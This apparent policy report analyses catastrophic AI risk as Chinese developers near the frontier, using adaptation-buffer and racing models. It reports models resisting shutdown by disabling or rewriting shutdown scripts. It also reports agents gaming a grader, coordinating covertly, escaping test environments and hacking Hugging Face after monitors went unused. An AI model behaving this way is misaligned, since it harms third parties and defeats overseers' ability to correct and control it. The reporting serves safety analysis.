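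A Chinese developer that reached parity in the first half of 2027 would probably know how well its model could hack, know much less about its other dangers, and still be under commercial pressure to publish the weights. A direct order from Beijing could override that pressure within days. The October registration rule, for example, took effect on the day the ministries announced it.

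## How much risk the developer's own systems would add as follower, equal or leader

The closer a Chinese developer came to the frontier, the more its models would add to the risk of misuse, because defenders would have had less time to prepare. Publishing the weights would increase that risk more than being a few months closer to the frontier. The risk of the developer losing control of a model inside the company depends much less on its position, since a follower still has to contain its own systems, though a leader would also have to discover its model's dangers itself.

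### Marginal risk as a product

An AI model can cause a catastrophe only if several things go wrong together. The model has to be capable of catastrophic harm, the safeguards around it have to fail, and society's defences, such as patched software and vaccines, have to let some of the harm through. The risk is the product:

risk = chance of dangerous capability × chance that safeguards fail × share of harm that defences do not stop

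Each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened, so the chance that safeguards fail is the chance for a model that really is dangerous. It will be high if the developer never tested for the danger and so built no safeguards against it. The result is the expected harm as a share of the harm the model could do if nothing stopped it.

Safety measures can act on any of the factors. Moonshot lowered the chance of dangerous capability when it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent did the same with its Hy4 model in November. Refusals, monitoring and account bans make safeguards less likely to fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society needs defences that reduce the harm from capabilities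 that have already spread, because controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Marginal risk is this product minus the harm that would have happened anyway. A second open-weight model of the same ability therefore adds almost nothing for criminals, while the first open-weight model to match a closed one adds a good deal.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

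Toner writes that catching up gets cheaper over time, and that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Export controls can therefore slow a rival at the frontier, but they cannot permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone.

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide availability of dangerous abilities or by forecasting them earlier. Toner suggests using the time to help power and water companies improve their security, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Since Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, they largely decide how long the buffer lasts.

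The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a model certainly has a dangerous capability and that its safeguards fail with a probability of 5 per cent. Suppose also that defences halve the remaining harm every six months after the capability first appears at the frontier. The risk from a follower is then

5% × 0.5^(lag in months ÷ 6)

This gives about 2.0 per cent at a lag of eight months, 3.1 per cent at four months and 5 per cent at parity. The table also includes a case with slower defences and one in which the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can remove the safeguards.

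| Developer's position | Closed model, harm halves every 6 months | Closed model, harm halves every 24 months | Open model, harm halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months behind | 2.0% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 4 months behind | 3.1% | 4.5% | 63% |
| Parity | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

In this example, publishing the weights multiplies the risk by 20 at any lag, while moving from eight months behind to parity multiplies it by only 2.5. An open model would have to trail by about 26 months to add as little risk as a closed one at parity. The lag matters less when defences improve slowly, as they probably do in biology, where new vaccines take far longer to develop than software patches.

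The halving starts only when defenders learn of the danger, so a company that keeps a model secret and warns nobody gives them no time. Toner also points out that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. AI also now progresses more in a month than it used to. Mowshowitz, who thought Kimi K3 was probably six months behind, wrote that "the months are denser now". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks set by UK AISI. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts.

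The cyber buffers of 2026 were short. Mythos Preview came out in April, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. K3 had by then completed UK AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so the buffer for that attack lasted less than four months from the launch of Mythos Preview. The strongest American models still completed the attack far more reliably. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Mythos Preview came out. UK AISI warned in July that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" (quoted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 465*, 2026).

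### Misuse of released weights

#### The case that thin practice matters little in a follower

If a model cannot do catastrophic harm, weak safeguards on it cannot cause a catastrophe. A Semafor columnist made a similar argument a week after Kimi K3's launch. He thought K3 was unimpressive at finding security flaws and that China's open models could not yet do much damage, though later ones might. He recommended preparing for that possibility because he thought a ban would be futile.

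The government tests in July supported him. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score. Even K3's success on the simulated network is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-defended targets. UK AISI and CAISI note that the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route for the attacker. They conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

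A follower also benefits from the leader's caution. By the time its model reaches a given level of ability, American developers have usually tested similarly able models, and software companies may have fixed the flaws those models found.

#### The case that open release makes it matter already

Attackers need the best model they can use freely, which may not be the best model in the world. To measure the American models' full ability, UK AISI and CAISI switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. So a Chinese model can trail the frontier by months and still be the most capable hacking tool that a criminal can run without interference.

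Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This confirms that criminals use the model, but does not show how much it contributed to the attacks or whether the hackers could have done the same with another one.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* extends the argument to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It claims that nobody can detect misuse once capable models run on local hardware. This is too strong for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which needs about ten of Nvidia's newest cards. Most people would have to rent that hardware from a company that could watch for abuse. But smaller models tend to reach the same ability later, and then the claim holds.

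In August, GLM-5.3 weakened the argument that followers lack dangerous abilities, which no longer holds for exploit building. Followers were still far behind the leaders in network attacks when the institutes tested K3.

There is less evidence on biology, because the joint assessment of K3 covered only cyber capability. Toner noted in 2025 that OpenAI considered its models close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Open models have since passed early-2025 American models in general ability. If their biological skills have improved as much, most of that buffer is gone, and weak safeguards matter for biology as well as cyber.

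#### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sets release conditions to address cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek was the first of the Chinese developers graded by the Future of Life Institute to publish a policy of this kind.

DeepSeek's risk management policy sorts unreleased models by how they compare with other developers' models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model once it passes the usual safety assessment. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model, but is still below the frontier, needs further analysis, protective measures and the approval of a new ethics committee. If a model reaches the frontier, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after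 documenting that the remaining risk is far enough below the company's red lines.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company makes the comparison separately in each risk area. A model with modest overall scores could therefore face the strictest conditions if it is good at hacking. DeepSeek must also test open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its website and API.

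This is close to marginal-risk reasoning, because it starts from what an attacker can already download. But the standard falls whenever another developer releases a dangerous model. Now that Z.ai has released GLM-5.3, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would meet the lightest conditions in that area, even if both models were dangerous. The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security and product, and outside experts join only by invitation. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The promised V4.1-Pro may be the first serious test of whether DeepSeek does.

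### Loss of control during internal use

An adaptation buffer gives much less protection against loss of control, a risk Toner excludes from her argument. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of dangerous tools, but none of managing machines more capable than themselves.

Each developer's internal systems are a separate source of accidents, whereas a second open model capable of hacking partly duplicates the first. Suppose, only for illustration, that three American developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous loss of control in a given year, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98^3). A fourth developer with the same 2 per cent chance raises the total to 7.8 per cent, and one with a 6 per cent chance raises it to 11.5 per cent. The newcomer adds nearly all of its own risk to the total in both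 cases, even if its models are months behind.

A lag still helps a follower somewhat, because its models become dangerous later, when it can learn from other companies' accidents. With fewer chips, it can also run fewer agents at once, so there are fewer chances for a serious accident. But a model's ability to escape depends on how capable it is and how well its developer contains it, not directly on how it ranks against other models.

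Two outside assessments found that DeepSeek's models sometimes resist shutdown. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 evaluations on V4.1-Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after being warned of imminent shutdown. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere. Fangcun found the model safer than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems.

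*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found the older V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant tests, which ran without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment but had no veto over the findings. This arrangement reflects better on DeepSeek's practice than the result does, although the assessment came out three months after the model.

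These percentages do not measure the chance of an escape, because both assessments used artificial situations and V4.1-Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The drop to 2 per cent suggests that much of the behaviour came from persistence with the task, which clearer instructions could restrain. DeepSeek's policy, as Liu describes it, distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that tends to do so. Persistence is useful in long tasks, so training better agents may also make them harder to stop.

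### Whether American practice is a safe baseline

American developers do not always have their own models under control, although people who compare them with Chinese developers often assume they do. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began while the company was training research models it did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone used an internal software service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning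 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July without understanding what the message board meant, and restarted its cyber evaluations. One of them, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers on outside systems. From 9 July they broke into a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and then into Hugging Face. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

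Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack. It used monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's later analysis found that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Giving the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. By comparison, the difference between an eight-month lag and parity in the illustrative example was a factor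 of 2.5.

Training had made the problem worse. During one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed, and some received rewards for solutions they found this way. Any developer that trains agents on tasks with checkable answers could make the same mistake, and Chinese developers rely heavily on such training.

#### Other incidents and the American response

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. UK AISI, which tests other developers' models, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

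Kimi K3's escape from a test environment in August did less damage than the American incidents. But *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) points out that the American incidents involved unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards, whereas K3 is available to the public. Moonshot cannot withdraw K3's weights the way an American company can withdraw a model that behaves badly in testing.

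After the attack, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out an independent investigation. OpenAI paused some training and now requires reasoning monitors in more of its internal work. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Liu, Anthropic later postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

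*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that the Hugging Face attack gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. It describes a cycle in which warning signs lead to more safety work, which reduces the warning signs and, in turn, the sense of danger. If that is right, some of the improvement could fade after a year with few warning signs.

The incidents are a reason to assume a smaller difference between Chinese and American practice, especially inside the companies, but they do not make a Chinese developer at the frontier any safer. If an American company with monitors, security staff and earlier warnings could miss its agents' behaviour for weeks, a company with less of each could miss it for longer. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so followers will have to deal with the same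 behaviour while they are still behind.

### Theft of weights

Stealing weights from a follower that publishes its models gains a thief little, because they are free a few weeks later. Stealing a closed follower's model, such as Qwen4-Max, is hardly more useful while similar open models exist. If the developer caught up with the leaders, its weights would be among the most valuable targets for theft in the world, and if it took the lead, they would be the most valuable. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would then have strong reasons to steal them.

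The developer's monitoring and account bans do not apply to stolen weights, so theft has some of the same effects as publication. In the illustrative example, a 10 per cent chance of theft, combined with the 5 per cent chance of other failures, would raise the total chance that safeguards fail to 14.5 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). The harm would depend on the thief. An intelligence service would probably keep the weights to itself, but a criminal group might sell or publish them and end the adaptation buffer at once.

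A developer cannot build this kind of protection in the week it reaches parity. Anthropic took 20 months to strengthen security for its weights after its first framework. The Hugging Face attack showed how quickly capable agents can move through a leading company's internal network. The agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, though OpenAI does not report that they took any weights. Human attackers with a similar model could try the same route.

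### What changes for a leader

A follower can use other people's tests. UK AISI had already run its network attack test on American models when it tested Kimi K3, so it could interpret the results. A leader's model may complete every task in the existing tests, in which case they can't measure how much more it can do. The leader then has to write harder tests before it knows which dangers to look for.

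The same problem affects DeepSeek's policy. A follower can estimate how much risk its release would add by comparing its model with more capable ones. A leader has no such models to compare with, so it has to judge directly how close its own model comes to causing a catastrophe. The policy calls for this judgement at the frontier, but making it is much harder than making a comparison.

Defenders would also have no defences ready. In the illustrative example, defences stop none of the harm, whether the developer is the leader or at parity. The leader's safeguards are more likely to fail because it is the first to face the danger. If that doubled the chance of failure, the risk from a closed model would rise from 5 to 10 per cent. If the leader published its weights on the first day, the capability would become widely available as soon as it appeared, leaving no adaptation buffer.

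A leading developer can give defenders a head start by initially limiting who can use its model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.ai took a smaller step when, according to Ding and Anderson, it warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. It is less clear whether a leading Chinese developer could warn American hospitals and power companies in time. Beijing might regard the flaws as a strategic asset, as Washington might if the positions were reversed.

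A leading Chinese developer would also probably have more money, more attention from regulators and stronger commercial reasons to keep its best model closed than today's Chinese developers do. These changes would help prevent misuse but do less to prevent accidents inside the company, which would have more capable agents and strong reasons to use them for its own research.

### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

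*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, treats safety as something that benefits every country, including those that didn't help pay for it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that such goods depend on individual efforts in different ways. If every landowner on an island builds a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so he called this a weakest-link good. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit protects the whole city, so the city's defence is a best-shot good.

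How easily criminals can get a dangerous capability depends mostly on the least careful developer that has it. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview delayed access to its skill at building exploits, but only until another developer published a model nearly as good. A follower can therefore add risk as soon as its models reach the dangerous level, even if the frontier has moved far beyond it. Similarly, where a single escaped agent could harm everyone, the risk depends mostly on the developer that contains its agents least carefully.

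Safety discoveries are best-shot goods, meaning that one company's success can be enough for everyone. If one company finds a new danger, invents a better monitor or repairs a widely used program, everyone benefits if it shares the result. A follower can rely on others for much of this work. A leader would often be the only company able to find the dangers of its newest model, although smaller developers and universities could still invent safety methods using weaker models.

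Most safety work requires someone to discover a method and every developer to apply it carefully. OpenAI had already built monitors that could have caught its agents, but the attack still happened because OpenAI did not run the monitors on those evaluations. Publishing such methods would let Chinese developers use them but could not ensure that they did.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with security or military uses. For example, a developer that receives a detailed test of whether a model can build exploits could use the test's tasks to train its own model to build them.

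## How a narrower gap changes the conduct of rivals and governments

A close follower can raise the risk of catastrophe even if its own models are harmless, because it gives the leader a reason to cut its safety work. A developer can spend an extra month on testing and keep its lead if its nearest rival is a year behind, but it may lose first place if the rival is only a month behind. The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. American officials cited Chinese progress as a reason not to regulate, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work while Chinese models were close.

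### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model of this pressure that later papers on AI races build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

score = c − s

Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is

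- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The leader can raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, which happens at

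leader's safety = Δ ÷ e

with a maximum of 1. This is an equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because losing is also worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5). If the lead doubles to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. If the lead instead halves from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

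In this example, the danger depends on how close the second team is to the leader, even though the second team builds nothing and causes no accident. It puts pressure on the leader because it would cut safety if that would win the race. A follower that would never do so would put no pressure on the leader, provided the leader believed this. Good safety practice at a Chinese developer could therefore make American developers more careful too, if outsiders could verify it.

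Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over teams whose capabilities are drawn at random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities between 0 and 1. In this range, a team can make up for any shortfall in capability by skimping on safety.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
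| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, with some exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is just behind it takes risks that it would not take if it had to guess. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, so that skimping on safety gains less, the risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 is zero when they know nothing, 15 per cent when each knows its own capability and 30 per cent when both know everything.

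The American and Chinese developers are closest to the case of full information, since anyone can test their released models. Published measurements should reassure the leader if they show a wide gap and worry it if they show a narrow one.

### Where the model fits badly

The second-placed developer is usually American. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the full-information case, only the runner-up affects the leader, so a Chinese developer in fourth place would have no effect.

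The pressure a rival puts on the leader depends on the ratio of the leader's lead to the enmity between them. An American rival two months behind with an enmity of 0.25 therefore exerts the same pressure as a Chinese rival eight months behind with an enmity of 1. If the Chinese rival narrows the gap to four months, the leader's safety halves. An agreement among the American developers would remove the domestic pressure, and their lead over the Chinese rival would then limit how far they could slow down together.

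The race in the model also has a single finish line. In reality, a developer that loses first place in one quarter can regain it in the next, and followers earn money even when they are behind. This weakens the incentive to cut corners, unless AI R&D automation lets an early lead compound.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption of the race model, that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. An attack on American hospitals with an open-weight Chinese model would not hurt them equally. The race model also assumes that a losing team cannot cause harm, although followers release AI models too. However, an accident inside a company may drive away customers and attract regulators' attention, which gives the company a selfish reason to be careful that the race model leaves out.

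Making a model safer does not always slow its developer down. Customers will not pay for agents that attack the wrong systems, so some safety work also makes a model easier to sell. The gains from skimping on safety are probably small compared with the American advantage in chips. If so, the real race resembles the version in which developers' capabilities vary widely and the risk is lower.

Some later work is more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage but a catastrophe would harm everyone. It finds that fear of coming second makes the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be, whereas in ordinary investment theory a large possible loss is a reason to wait. The intuition is that a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway cannot avoid the danger by holding back. That conclusion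 depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do, and talks and inspections could change those expectations.

### What developers and officials did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its new policy made a pause depend on a significant lead over competitors, a condition close to the model's equation. In the summer, David Sacks cited Kimi K3 to argue against regulation. At the September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

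The companies' own conduct is harder to fit to the model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although Chinese models had come close to the leader on some rankings over the summer. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively.

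Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Under a new rule, it will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to research more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

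Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's six-week delay, because they never saw the original schedule and cannot check when pretraining starts. The company also kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2 in November. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The delay is probably real but modest, since six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

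Anthropic gave up more in an earlier decision, when it held back Mythos, a valuable model, from February to June while others were catching up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

These cases show that companies can slow down even with a close rival, though a close rival may still make slowdowns shorter and rarer. The attack on Hugging Face and the summer's other incidents gave the companies new reasons for caution while the gap was narrow, so nobody can tell how long they would have paused with a two-year lead. Not every company slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

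OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now want common standards that would bind their competitors too, so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out. The founder of an AI video start-up, quoted by Freedom Bunker, replies that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let the incumbents shut out newcomers. The request is plainly self-interested, but it is also what the racing model predicts from a company that would like to be more careful and fears being overtaken.

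### Three positions on the American lead

#### Keep the lead and spend it on safety

Supporters of this position want export controls to hold China back while American developers use some of the time gained for safety work. They assume that the controls work, that the developers will spend the time on safety, and that the lead is long enough for that work to matter.

Amodei is close to this view. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states as far as verification allowed. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly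 reduce the risk.

By his own numbers, a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to allow a delay of one to two years unless controls lengthen it or China slows down as well. The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would shorten the lead by less than that, because developers could continue their research with older models. Even so, the plan seems to allow a delay of months more reliably than one of years.

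#### Race

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as making speed the main goal of AI policy in order to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A government that races avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Like the first position, racing therefore includes export controls, but the government does not use its lead to slow down.

Racing makes sense if the winner gains a large and lasting advantage, the rival will not slow down, and the danger from haste is smaller than the danger from losing. Trump expressed the first premise as "But whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Better American models can help defenders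 find flaws sooner. But Bessent's claim that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models overlooks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing has severe problems even when judged by national self-interest. The weakest premise in the case for racing is that the first country to build a system much more capable than people will benefit, because it may gain nothing if nobody can yet control such a system. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic competes at the frontier partly to show that careful practice can succeed, and he thinks this draws others into the race as well as towards better practice.

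#### Agree on limits with China

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. No American lead is that long, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then hard negotiation. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

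This position assumes that Beijing would accept limits and that each side could check the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, so the position need not rely on goodwill. Its main weakness is that it starts with a complete American pause, which would let Chinese developers catch up within roughly a year. If the talks lasted that long, the fallback would begin with the two countries level.

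The choice among the three options depends most on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. The present lead could provide enough time if the work takes a few months, but if it takes many years, only an agreement could, however difficult it would be to reach.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent leads the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side.

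On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Five days later, Washington announced its limits on rented computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A China Daily editorial had already complained that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

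The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and Xinhua reported that Xi had urged Trump to help keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might control or stifle the technology.

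UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is uncertain whether it took place. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, and noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

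So far the talks have produced channels and an oral understanding, but no limit on what either country's developers may build. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has suggested that the two sides next agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Either topic would be easier to negotiate than a limit on capability, because neither requires anyone to give up a lead. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

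### What Beijing might do with a lead

Chinese officials have never had to decide how to use the most capable model in the world, so their statements as followers are weak evidence of how they would act if they had it. Beijing gives up little by calling for human control of AI, because limits on frontier models would bind the Americans first. Senior Chinese experts are also unwilling to slow their own industry. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal.

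In the racing model, the leader takes the least care when its lead is small and enmity is high. A Chinese lead would probably be small at first, and American rivals with far more chips would be close behind. Beijing might also want to use its lead before losing it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

Beijing has a stronger means of restraint than Washington now uses. It could order a developer to keep a model private, delay it or share the work with domestic rivals. Armstrong and colleagues find that merging teams usually reduces the risk. The draft export controls of October suggest that Beijing would at least keep its most dangerous models in China. That would limit misuse abroad, but the Chinese army and security services could still use them.

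A Chinese lead in AI might end American restraint and could make both sides less careful. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and officials who already treat AI as a race would have a stronger case for dropping safety rules.

### Whether parity makes agreement or sabotage likelier

Parity increases what both sides could gain from an agreement. In the racing model with an enmity of 0.5, two equal teams take no precautions, so disaster is certain and each expects a payoff of 0. If both agreed to take full precautions and each had an even chance of winning, each could expect 0.75. With a lead of 0.4, full precautions would raise the leader's expected payoff only from 0.8 to 1 and the follower's from 0.4 to 0.5.

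But parity also makes cheating more tempting. If two equal teams have both promised complete safety, either can make its victory almost certain by cutting its precautions very slightly, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to nearly 1. With a lead of 0.4, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.6 to win, and would gain only 0.1. An agreement between equals is therefore worth more but needs closer inspection. Evaluators inside the companies, of the kind Amodei proposes, could do some of this inspection if both countries accepted them.

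A narrower gap could also lead to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The state would first spy on the project, then disrupt its training with covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort attack its data centres. In their view, since every major power knows this, none should risk a bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

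Such deterrence works only if each side can see when the other is close to a decisive advantage, can set the other's project back by a useful amount, and can convince the other beforehand that an attack would follow. If these conditions hold, deterrence could give both governments a reason to accept limits, because a project that rivals can inspect is less likely to provoke an attack.

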